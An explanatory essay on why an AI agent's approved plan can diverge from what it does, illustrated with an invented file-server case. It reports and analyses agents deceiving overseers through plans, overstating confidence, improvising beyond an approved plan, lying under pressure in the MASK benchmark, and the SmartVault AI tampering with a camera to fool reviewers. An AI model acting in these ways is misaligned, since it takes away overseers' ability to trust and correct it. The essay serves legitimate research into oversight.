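# Why an AI agent's honest plan can differ from what it does

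## What a stated plan is, and three ways execution departs from it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions with software tools, seeing the results and choosing the next action. A language model can only produce text on its own, but tools let it edit files, run programs, search the web and send messages. People now give agents jobs that take dozens or even hundreds of actions, and few users want to confirm each one. Several products therefore have the agent first write down what it is going to do, so that a person can read and approve this stated plan before the agent changes anything.

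The execution is everything the agent does after stating its plan, together with the effects of those actions. It can differ from the plan in three ways. The agent may have given a false account of its intentions, it may have described them truthfully but then done something else, or it may have done exactly what it described and caused an effect that nobody had mentioned.

### The action loop

*Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code, from agents, in which the language model decides what to do next. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where it is difficult or impossible to predict how many steps the work will need. So people tend to give agents the tasks whose steps are hardest to write down in advance.

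Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) names four components of an agent. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the instructions and guardrails around the model. The tools are the services the model can use, such as an email program or an expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines which files, websites and systems it can reach.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free space on the company's file server. The agent would work in a loop like the one that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a description of the available tools and the employee's request. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool request, such as a command to list the contents of a folder. If it produces a tool request, the harness runs the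 command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which can then use the folder's contents to choose the next command. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, and control returns to the employee. The model therefore chooses each command after the first using results that were not available when the work began.

Bolin also points out that an agent's output includes any changes its tool calls make to the machine, not just its closing message. On the file server, the message might read "I have freed 400 gigabytes", but the company cares about the state of its disks.

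The prompt grows during a run, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version when it passes a certain length. A plan the agent wrote at the start is part of this text. Codex also gives the model a tool for updating its plan, so the plan can change during the run.

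### Putting a plan up for approval

The employee with the full file server is careful and asks for a plan first. The agent looks around the server without changing anything and states six steps:

1. List the files that nobody has opened for a year.
2. Check them against the company's index of files that have to stay on the server, and leave those out.
3. Copy the remaining files to the archive.
4. Verify the copies.
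5. Delete the originals.
6. Report what was moved and how much space is free.

The case is invented, but the procedure is ordinary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, edits stay blocked until the user approves, except in sessions where the user has enabled bypassing permission checks. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. Snowflake, a data company, offers a similar mode for its own agent. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the planning agent can search and ask questions but cannot modify files. For long jobs with Codex, OpenAI recommends a plan document, which lets users check the approach before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* reports that a document very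 like its template enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

Anthropic observes that when an agent asks for permission before each of several dozen actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. It introduced plan mode so that users could approve a whole plan instead. This shifts their oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where, in Anthropic's experience, they most want to exercise judgment.

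A user who approves a plan also decides, in the same keystroke, how closely anyone will watch the agent carry it out. In Claude Code, the user can approve the plan and keep every later edit subject to review, or approve it and let the agent work without routine questions while a second model screens its actions. The third option sends the agent back to planning.

The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's implementation in December 2025 and reports in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) that the plan a user approves is a text file with no further structure. The agent writes the file, reads it back when planning ends and starts working from it. The model is instructed to include only the recommended approach and to keep the text short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to execute. In the version he examined, the agent still had its editing tools during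 planning, and the only safeguard was repeated instructions not to use them. The current documentation describes a block on edits that ends when the user approves the plan.

The model reads the plan as part of its prompt and then chooses actions one at a time, as before. The harness does not execute the plan file line by line, as a computer runs a program. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes this common arrangement as one where the plan is available to the agent but not enforced, and calls a mismatch between the plan and the agent's actions the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap".

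### One path and all the others

A list of steps is a plan, whereas a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does after each possible observation. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) give the standard definition in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. A policy π is a function π: H → A, where H is the set of observable histories and A is the set of available actions. An observable history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A fixed list of steps, which they call a straight-line plan, is the special case in which the next action depends only on how many steps the agent has already taken, regardless of what it has observed.

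They also explain when a straight-line plan is good enough. The agent must know the initial situation with certainty, predict the effects of its own actions perfectly, and foresee every outside event and its consequences. Under this "omniscience assumption", a fixed list does as well as any plan that responds to what happens. None of these conditions holds on the file server. The agent has not read every folder, it may not know how much room the archive has, and other people and programs use the server while the agent works.

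*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a small example of how much an agent can gain by seeing the result of one move before choosing the next. The agent makes two moves, each either up or down. If it starts with down, it earns 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, a coin toss decides which of two places it lands in. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing. In the other, these rewards are reversed. If the agent must fix both moves beforehand, either plan that begins with up has an expected reward of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so its best plan begins with down and earns 20. If it can see where it has landed before choosing its second move, it can start with up and earn 30 every time.

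Suppose this better agent has to state its plan as two moves. It can truthfully say that it will go up first, but it intends its second move to be up in one place and down in the other. If it has to name a single second move, it will be wrong half the time, so an honest answer would have to be conditional. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) makes the same point with a building that has two passages. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" are both fixed continuations, and neither is the same as entering and then taking whichever passage is open. Engineers call fixed planning open-loop and responsive planning closed-loop, and *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025), a survey, applies the distinction to planners that use language models.

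An agent that runs in the loop described above has a policy in this sense, but it is unwritten and implicit in the model, the harness and the text accumulated so far. Writing it out would be impractical even for a short task. Suppose each of the six steps on the file server were a single action with only three possible results: success, partial success or failure. A complete policy would need one entry for the first action, three for the second, nine for the third and so on up to 243 for the sixth, 364 in all. The stated plan gives only the six entries along the path where every action succeeds. "Verify the copies" implies that the agent will do something if a copy is damaged, but the plan does not specify what.

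Developers know this and build agents that can revise their plans. Anthropic writes that an agent will often encounter things its plan did not cover, and gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it might ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy and, with the user's consent, add what it learns to the plan and continue.

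### Errors, side effects and improvised steps

Divergence is any difference between the stated plan and the execution, including effects the plan did not mention. Carrying out a step in more detail than the plan gave does not count. If the fifth step, "delete the originals", takes nine hundred commands, they are all part of that step. Divergence on the file server can happen in three ways.

The agent may fail to do what it meant to do. Suppose the index is out of date because the auditors asked the company in spring to keep forty folders of contracts on the server, and nobody entered them. The agent compares its list with the index, finds no match and treats the contracts as files it can move. It copies them to the archive, verifies that the copies are perfect, deletes the originals and reports that it left every file in the index alone. The agent meant to leave out the files that have to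 stay, but it moved some of them by mistake, and every later step ran correctly on a list that was already wrong. Anthropic lists the potential for compounding errors as one of the drawbacks of letting agents work on their own.

An agent can also do exactly what it intended and cause something else as well. Suppose this time the index is complete, but the old files include pay tables that a quarterly payroll job needs. The job only checks that the files are in place and never opens them, so the agent was right to list them as unopened, and no rule required them to stay. The agent carries out all six steps as described. Three weeks later, the quarter ends and the payroll job stops because the files are gone. This is a side effect, a result of the agent's actions that is neither part of its goal nor part of the means to it.

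Side effects of this kind are easy to miss because, as Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain, an action's effects can depend on anything in the current state of the world, while the agent can base its choice only on what it has observed and remembers. They also stress that decisions should be based on the combined effect of an action and the outside events that accompany it. Deleting the pay tables did no harm until the job ran, and the job had run without trouble while the tables existed. A reviewer would not find the damage in the agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its actions and observations, because the agent's run ended before the payroll stopped.

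Finally, the agent may form a new intention while carrying out the plan. Suppose the archive is full after a third of the files, and the copy command returns an error that the plan doesn't address. The agent could stop and ask, compress the files, or leave the rest where they are. Instead it finds a shared drive that has plenty of room and that its account happens to have access to, and copies the remaining files there. This is an improvised deviation, a step that the agent chooses during execution and that the stated plan did not contain. It may turn out well, if the drive is safe and the employee is glad to find the job done, or badly, if the drive is open to outside contractors who should never see the files.

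One run can contain all of these. If the shared drive also fills up and another team's backups fail, that is a side effect of an improvised deviation.

Of the other ways to classify agent failures, the closest to this one is in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which looks for failures within and between an agent's goal, plan and actions, and scores a run on seven metrics. Plan quality measures whether the plan suits the goal, plan adherence whether the actions follow the plan, and tool calling whether the agent used each tool properly and read its output faithfully. The copying to a shared drive would lower the plan adherence score unless the agent had revised its plan first, because the metric also accepts replanned steps. A user who approved the original plan would probably still see the copying as a departure from it. The outdated index might not lower the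 tool calling score, because the agent read the index faithfully and the framework doesn't assess the quality of the tools themselves. None of the seven metrics covers what else the agent's actions changed, so the stopped payroll would not be recorded.

The framework can still serve its purpose of finding out why an agent failed at its task. In the main test, automated judges applying its metrics identified 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked. But the agents in that test were answering research questions, which probably leaves few lasting changes, while mistakes on a file server can be harder to undo.

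None of the three divergences involves a lie. When the agent listed its six steps, it intended to carry them out and expected them to work, so the plan was honest even though it turned out to be inaccurate. A deceptive agent would have written "archive" while intending from the start to copy the files to the shared drive. The server's logs could look identical in both cases, with the same files in a place the plan never named, but the two agents would have had different intentions when they wrote the third step.

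## What makes a statement of a plan honest, and for how long

People's actions are also weak evidence of whether they meant what they said. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which 42 people could talk to an AI partner before each round and then chose whether to cooperate. In the main analysis, players who said they would cooperate defected 27.6% of the time. Some may have lied, and others may have changed their minds a moment later.

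### Intention, forecast and contingency

A plan can convey an intention, a forecast and a contingency. When the agent on the file server writes "copy the remaining files to the archive", it tells the employee what it intends to do. The employee will probably also infer that the agent expects the files to fit there. A fuller plan might add what the agent will do if they don't, such as stop and ask.

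Philosophers call promising and asserting speech acts, because people do them by speaking. In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) gives each a sincerity condition, a state of mind the speaker must be in for the act to be sincere. Someone who promises to do something must intend to do it, and someone who asserts something must believe it. Searle treats a prediction as an assertion about the future, so a sincere prediction requires belief. He also describes "If John will leave the room, I will leave also" as a hypothetical expression of intention. A contingency in a plan has the same form, and it is sincere when the agent intends to act that way if the need arises.

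Accuracy is a separate matter, as some variations on the file server show:

| What the agent writes | Sincere but inaccurate | Insincere but accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: "I will copy the files to the archive" | The agent means to, but the archive fills up and it uses a shared drive | The agent means to use the shared drive, cannot connect to it and uses the archive |
| Forecast: "This will free 400 gigabytes" | The agent believes it, but has misjudged the sizes and frees 250 | The agent expects 250, writes 400 to win approval and happens to free 400 |
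| Contingency: "If a copy is damaged, I will keep the original" | The agent means to, but deletes the wrong file | The agent means to delete everything, but the server refuses to delete that original |

A contingency may also go untested. If every copy is perfect, the employee never learns what the agent would have done with a damaged one.

A plan can be sincere about what the agent intends but not about what it expects. An agent might fully intend to copy everything to the archive while hiding its belief that the job will take all weekend. But intention and belief are not independent. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, philosophers widely hold that having an intention requires a belief of some sort, and Searle thinks that nobody can intend an act without believing it possible. An agent that believes the archive has no room can hardly intend to copy the files there.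 *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (Ogleznev, 2019) cites Berislav Marušić's stronger view that sincerity in promising involves believing that one will do the thing. An employee who approves a plan relies on both the intention and the forecast, so an honest plan has to match what the agent intends and what it expects.

A statement of a plan can be honest without being complete. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that are only partly filled in. A person can firmly intend to go to Paris in May without having chosen a train. Similarly, an agent can sincerely intend to archive the files before it has settled which folder to copy first or what to do if the archive fills up. Its statement would be dishonest if it had already decided on the shared drive and left that out to make the employee think the question was open.

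### Two shopping lists

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, denied that philosophers can explain expressions of intention by relying on our intuitive sense of how they differ from predictions. Her best-known illustration of the difference is a pair of shopping lists. In Searle's version, from *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, a man goes round a supermarket with his wife's list of beans, butter, bacon and bread, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, but the shopper was supposed to make his basket match his list, and the detective to make his list match the basket.

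If the detective realises at home that the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, he can cross out "bacon" and write "pork chops". The shopper cannot correct his mistake by changing his list, because the mistake was in what he bought.

An agent's plan contains both forecasts and intentions. "This will free 400 gigabytes" is a forecast, and if only 250 become free, the agent should correct the number. "Copy the remaining files to the archive" is an intention, and if the agent puts the files on a shared drive instead, it has departed from what the employee approved. Changing "archive" to "shared drive" afterwards would make the plan an accurate record of what happened, but not of what the employee approved. Agents that can update their plans as they work may overwrite the old text, and an employee who opens the file at the end will then see a plan that matches what the agent did.

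It is not always obvious which kind a sentence is. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe's test is whether the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to the speaker's description of a future action. If someone asks the agent why it will copy the files to the archive, it can suitably answer "to free space on the server". But if asked why the copying will take two hours, it should give evidence, such as the size of the files and the speed of the connection.

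### Comparing a statement with a belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty in language models measure how much the models know. To measure honesty separately, their own test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the listener believe the statement.

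Each item in the test concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as that the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to deny the proposition, such as a request to draft a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Then they ask about the proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check whether the model's answers are consistent. A second language model converts each response into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the pressured statement contradicts a consistent belief, the researchers count it as a lie. If the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief, they record that separately.

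Accuracy here depends on whether the model's belief, rather than its statement, matches the truth. A model that writes that the poverty rate was "below 5%" when it was higher is honest but inaccurate if it believes the rate was 4%. If it knows the true rate, it is lying, even though it counts as accurate.

Accuracy and honesty diverged, as the definitions would lead one to expect. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). In a table of ten prominent models, the share of items on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the method can also be applied to plans.

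A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which summarised the work, questioned whether the method detects lies, since the findings might show only that more capable models are better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. A check by Ren and colleagues partly answers this objection. They asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether statements it had made under pressure were true, and its answers agreed with the method's verdict in 83.6% of cases. So the model could usually tell that it had written something false, but that doesn't show whether it meant anyone to believe it. The researchers built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately.

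The method would be harder to apply to plans. The poverty rate in 2020 is fixed, and a model presumably has a belief about it before anyone asks. But an agent asked what it will do when the archive is full may decide on the spot. A tester could put the question to several fresh copies of the same session and compare the answers. If they disagreed, the agent probably had not decided what to do, and a confident sentence about it in the plan would not have reported an existing decision. The next section covers how well agents predict their own actions.

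Some statements in a plan are easier to check because the agent has just read the relevant facts. One of MASK's six kinds of prompt works this way. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as giving the model certain facts privately and encouraging it to tell the user something else, so the tester doesn't need to ask what the model believes. If the agent's inspection of the file server showed 50 gigabytes free in the archive and its plan promises to store 400 there, a reviewer can find the contradiction in the trajectory. The reviewer would still have to rule out that the agent overlooked the figure.

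### Risks left out and guesses stated as facts

Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that some old program still needs one of the files, and its plan doesn't mention this. MASK would not count the omission as a lie, because Ren and colleagues test for false statements and exclude deception by withholding the truth. The omission is also defensible, since a plan that listed every remote risk would be too long to read, and an agent that expects no trouble gives a fair impression by mentioning none.

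That excuse is weaker when the possible harm is large. An employee might care more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the company's only set of accounts than about a one-in-three chance of having to run the copy twice. If the agent knows this and leaves the risk out because it expects the employee to refuse, it is trying to make the employee believe that the plan carries no risk worth weighing, which it doesn't believe itself. That motive makes the plan deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. One way to probe an agent's reason for leaving out a risk is to ask it directly about the worst thing that could happen.

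Leaving a risk out of a plan is not dishonest if the agent never thought of it. The agent whose work stopped the payroll did not know that the payroll job existed, so it had no belief to hide and its plan was honest. The employee might fairly complain that the agent should have looked harder, but that complaint is about care or competence. If the agent had written "I have checked that no program depends on these files" without checking, however, it would have made a false statement about its own work.

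A guess stated as a certainty is harder to classify. Searle points out that speech acts with the same purpose can differ in strength, as "I guess Bill stole the money" differs from "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a later version of the theory in which the state of mind a speaker expresses also has a degree of strength. So an agent that writes "the archive has enough room" when it only thinks so expresses a stronger belief than it has. If the archive does have enough room, the sentence was accurate, but the agent misrepresented how much it knew. The employee might have checked the archive first if the agent had written "probably".

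MASK would tend to miss this, because it doesn't count an assertion as a lie when the model has no consistent belief about the proposition, however confidently the model writes. That rule is sensible for a test meant to avoid false accusations, but it leaves a large gap for plans, because an agent that has not yet seen most of the server has to guess at much of what it will find.

The most awkward case is an agent whose plan has no influence on its actions. Suppose the agent writes a plan because the product requires one, then ignores it and does what it would have done anyway. The plan may be accurate if it happens to describe the agent's usual behaviour, but it is doubtful that the agent ever had the intention the plan appears to report.

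People sometimes speak this way too. Ogleznev discusses the linguist Inge Egner's research on promising in some West African cultures, including that of the Koma in rural Ghana. A person there may say "I will come to the ceremony" out of politeness when both sides know that he won't, and the question of sincerity doesn't arise. A plan that a model writes as a formality could also be harmless if the employee understood it as one. But the employee reads it as a description of what will happen to the server and approves it on that basis.

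On Searle's account, an agent that states a plan but lacks the intention to carry it out is insincere, because stating the plan makes it responsible for having that intention. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, the agent is lying only if it believes something different from what it wrote. An agent with no view of its own future actions, or a mistaken one, would not be lying. It would be closer to a person who sincerely says "I am going to start running every morning" and is wrong about what motivates them.

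### Whether a language model has intentions to report

All of this assumes that an agent can intend something. The best argument for this starts from what intentions do. In Bratman's theory, they guide reasoning and organise activity over time. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* adds that agents with limited resources need prior intentions that resist reconsideration, because such agents cannot keep reopening every question. None of these roles obviously requires a human brain. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalises Bratman's roles, partly as a specification for artificial agents, and includes the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. An agent does much of what Bratman describes when it decides to archive the files, works out which command will do it, and tries again when the command fails.

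There is also evidence that language models have something like beliefs. Ren and colleagues note that a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. They found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often.

However, evidence of what a model believes doesn't establish that it intends anything. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argues that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs, because people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do. A model might have detailed beliefs about the file server and still settle nothing until it produces the next command. What looks like a settled intention may also be only a text file. If someone deleted the plan from the prompt halfway through, the agent might carry on quite differently, whereas a shopper who loses his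 list usually remembers what he came to buy.

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between theories that treat intention as a mental state that explains action and theories that do not. Waiting for that dispute to end before deciding whether to trust an agent's plan would be unwise.

In the modest sense needed here, an agent intends a step if its commitment to the step guides what it does later and survives small changes in its circumstances. To test this, an experimenter could replace "archive" in the agent's plan with the name of another approved location and see whether the files go there. If they do, the plan text is at least part of what guides the agent. If they still go to the archive, something else is guiding it, and the experimenter should look for the intention there or doubt that there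 is one. The answer could differ from step to step, so an agent might firmly intend to delete the originals but have no intention about what to do with a damaged copy.

### When a true statement stops being true

An honest plan can become misleading while its text stays the same. At ten o'clock the agent writes that it will copy the files to the archive, and it intends to do so. At eleven the archive is full, and the agent decides to use the shared drive instead. At noon the employee still believes the files will go to the archive, which the agent knows is false.

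English judges dealt with a similar problem in *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a case about the sale of a medical practice. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*, the seller told the buyers in January 1934 that the practice had an income of £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and the practice declined, but nobody told the buyers before they signed the contract in May. The Court of Appeal held that the seller should have told them. Lord Wright reasoned that a statement made to induce someone to enter a contract is a "continuing representation", as if the seller kept repeating it until the buyers signed. The statement was true when the seller made it but substantially false by the time the buyers acted on it, a problem Bigwood calls "supervening falsification" in *Pre-contractual misrepresentation and the limits of the principle in With v. O'Flanagan*.

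A speaker can also discover that a statement was false from the start. In 1878 an English judge, Mr Justice Fry, held that a negotiator who makes a false statement in good faith, and discovers the error while negotiations continue, must correct it. Alexi, a legal research company, reproduces a Canadian judgment that quotes him.

American securities law separates these situations more sharply. A company has a duty to correct a statement to investors if it learns that the statement was false when made. A duty to update would apply if the statement was reasonable at the time but later events made it misleading. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the duty to correct but rejected a duty to update, reasoning that the rule against securities fraud does not make a speaker liable for later events. Other courts have been more willing to require an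 update. In the *Time Warner* securities litigation (1993), the company had said it was looking for partners to help reduce its debt while it was also considering a sale of new shares. The appeals court in New York held that a company that announces a goal and an intended way of reaching it may have to disclose an alternative once it is seriously considering one.

On the file server, if the agent tells the employee that none of the listed files has to stay and then finds the auditors' letter about the contracts, its statement was wrong from the beginning and needs correcting. If the archive fills up and the agent chooses the shared drive instead, its statement was true when the agent made it but now needs an update.

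The second duty is the disputed one, and a change of plan is a difficult case for it even in England, because a plan concerns what someone will do rather than an existing fact such as the income of a medical practice. In the High Court of Australia's *Carr v. Westward Ho Gold Development No Liability and Peat*, a judge held that a company's letter saying it would issue shares contained a promise and no representation of fact, so it could not support an action for deceit. In *Wales v Wadham* (1977), a wife honestly said she would never remarry but later decided that she would. An English judge held that she did not have to tell her husband about the change while they negotiated a divorce settlement.

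These judges were deciding who should bear a loss, and they had reason to be careful about making people liable for changing their minds. An employee who lets an agent work on a server only needs to know what the agent is going to do. Lord Wright's reasoning fits that need well, because the agent stated its plan to get approval, is still acting on that approval, and knows that the employee's understanding of the plan is out of date.

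### What an agent would have to report

In *With v O'Flanagan*, the seller's duty to correct his statement lasted only until the buyers signed. An agent's duty would have to start at the equivalent point, when the employee approves the plan, because the employee relies on the plan most after that, while the agent works alone.

An agent's duty to report changes to its plan could not cover every change. An agent that revised its plan every five minutes during a seven-hour run would send 84 notices, and the employee might stop reading them, as some users do with permission requests. Most revisions would not interest the employee anyway. For example, the agent might copy the sales folder before the legal folder because the legal folder is busy.

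A workable duty would require the agent to report any change that might have altered the employee's decision to approve, such as moving the files to a different drive. The agent would have to report the change before acting, because once the files are on a drive open to outside contractors, it is too late for the employee to object. For a step like this, the agent would also have to wait for an answer.

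The agent has to judge what matters to the employee, and it can get this wrong. It may not know that contractors can open the drive, and so see the change as a convenient solution. The employee could reduce the problem by listing in advance the kinds of changes the agent must always report, such as a new destination for data, a deletion that the plan did not list or a new person with access. If the employee has also approved a contingency in the original plan, such as "if the archive fills up, stop and ask", the agent has much less to judge when that happens.

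The agent also has to notice that it has departed from the plan. In English law, the duty to correct an earlier statement arises when the speaker knows it has become untrue. If the harness has shortened the plan to "move old files off the server" during a long run, using the shared drive will look consistent with the shortened version. So the harness should keep the approved text unchanged, store revisions separately and have the agent compare the two before any step that is hard to undo. The section on improvised steps covers whether agents actually tell users when they change course.

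A duty to update could also encourage agents to write vague plans. The *Time Warner* court found that the company had no duty to update its more hopeful remarks about finding partners because they were too indefinite. An agent that wrote "move the files somewhere suitable" would hardly ever have to report a change. Its plan would stay true for the whole run, but the employee would learn almost nothing from it.

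## How much of its own execution an honest agent can foresee

Suppose the agent on the file server never misstates what it intends or expects. Before approving its six steps, the employee could ask, "What will happen if you carry out this plan?" An honest agent would mention any harm it expected, so the employee might conclude that a plan is safe to approve if an honest agent mentions none.

That conclusion depends on four premises:

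1. The agent has a belief about the harm when it states the plan.
2. The employee asks a question that brings this belief out.
3. The employee understands the answer.
4. The agent will act as it predicts.

An agent can be perfectly honest while any of these premises is false.

### The diamond in the vault

The case for relying on honest answers is strongest when a machine's plans are too complicated for people to follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system operates the building's equipment. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted result looks best to people.

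A sequence of actions that looks good on camera might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. A person who saw the predicted picture of a diamond on its pedestal would approve. But the predictor could hardly have got that picture right without using the information that something would happen to the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, because the system uses it but doesn't show it.

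If the system answered honestly, the person would only need to ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and reject any plan that got a "no", without understanding the plan or how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers to such questions, about things people already understand, would be enough to make even powerful AI systems safe to use.

Training a system to answer this way is difficult because people can check its answers only in simple cases, where they can tell what happened in the vault. In those cases, a system that reports the predictor's information gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, and then the trainers have no reliable answers to train on. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample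 to every method they considered.

Even a complete solution would have a limit, which is part of how the paper defines success. When someone asks the system a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A false answer meets this standard if the system has no better one. The paper acknowledges that an AI unaware that there could be an adversary cannot defend anyone against one.

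### Forecasts the agent never made

The SmartVault chooses its plan by predicting the result, so the prediction exists before anyone approves the plan. A language-model agent may choose a plan without predicting its result. The agent on the file server might propose deleting the originals because that is the usual way to free space after archiving, without predicting the state of the company's systems three weeks later. Even a perfect method for extracting the agent's knowledge would then reveal nothing about the payroll.

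Asking could still help, because a question can prompt the agent to investigate. If the employee asks whether any program depends on the files, the agent might search the server's scheduled jobs and find the one that runs the payroll.

Searching also has limits. The auditors' request to keep the contracts may exist only in a letter that nobody scanned. Another department may decide tonight to copy its video recordings to the archive, filling it by tomorrow, and a search this afternoon can't reveal that. An honest agent can say that it doesn't know what other people will do, but it can't predict everything they might do.

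The agent can also only partly foresee its own later steps, because to predict its fiftieth command exactly, it would have to predict the results of the first 49. It can usually predict the general course of the work much better than the individual commands. But the details can matter a great deal, as when the agent picks another drive because the archive is full.

### Questions and answers that miss the problem

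Suppose the agent suspects that some program expects to find the files in their old place. The employee asks "Will the files be safe?", and the agent truthfully replies that it will verify every copy before deleting anything. It doesn't mention the program because the employee asked only about the files. A helpful agent would probably volunteer its suspicion, but then the argument relies on the agent's judgment about what the employee wants to know, as well as its honesty.

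A single confidence figure can also hide why an agent is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent asked to "find me a shirt" may have low confidence either because many shirts are similar or because the user gave no colour or size. Matsnev's method has the agent report its confidence in its next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. If that uncertainty passes a set threshold, the agent must ask the user for clarification.

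Matsnev tested the method with five models on a set of tasks, half of which deliberately lacked necessary details. Agents were graded by F1 score, which combines how often their questions were warranted with how many of the unclear tasks they asked about. On simulated household tasks, the average score was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence figure. On the file server, an agent might be 95% sure that it can archive everything unopened for a year but only 60% sure that this is what the employee means by "old files". The method can bring out that second doubt only if the agent has it, so an agent that confidently misreads the request will not ask.

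The employee also has to understand the answer. *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers an AI that tracks bacteria and a person who has never heard of them. If the AI translates its knowledge into the person's terms, the answer leaves out the bacteria. The person learns that someone is "sick" and that sickness behaves unpredictably. Similarly, an employee who doesn't know about scheduled jobs might hear that "some reports may occasionally fail" and assume the problem is minor.

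Christiano and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to get answers to questions that already make sense to the person, and they acknowledge that important things may happen that the person has no way to ask about. This concession is serious when a machine plans in ways nobody understands. It matters less for office work, because the agent can usually explain a scheduled job in two sentences.

### Predicted success and actual success

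An employee would want an honest agent to at least estimate well whether its plan will work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose problems usually require changes to several files of an existing program. One agent attempted each task, and automated tests determined whether it succeeded. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success.

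Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the task and the program's files but could not change or run anything, much like an agent in plan mode. The researchers also asked for estimates at three points during the attempt and again when the work was finished. In one version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. These are the averages:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
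|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Kaddour and colleagues' best-known comparison, a predicted success rate of 77% against an actual rate of 22%, comes from Gemini's reviews of finished work. Gemini's average estimate was 99% at the stage when a person would approve a plan.

Asking agents to look for bugs produced the most realistic estimates for all three models, though they were still far too high. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. An agent looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and gave the change 25%. The change failed. This kind of review comes too late to help anyone decide whether to approve a plan, because the agent needs a finished change to examine.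 An employee could instead ask an agent to find faults in the plan, but Kaddour and colleagues did not test that.

Estimates made during the work were not a reliable warning either. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded. An employee who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that were going to succeed.

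### Approving a hundred plans

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 77% chance happen about 77% of the time. Suppose an employee approves 100 plans, and the agent gives each a 77% chance of success. The employee expects 23 plans to fail, but if the agent succeeds as often as Gemini did, 78 will fail.

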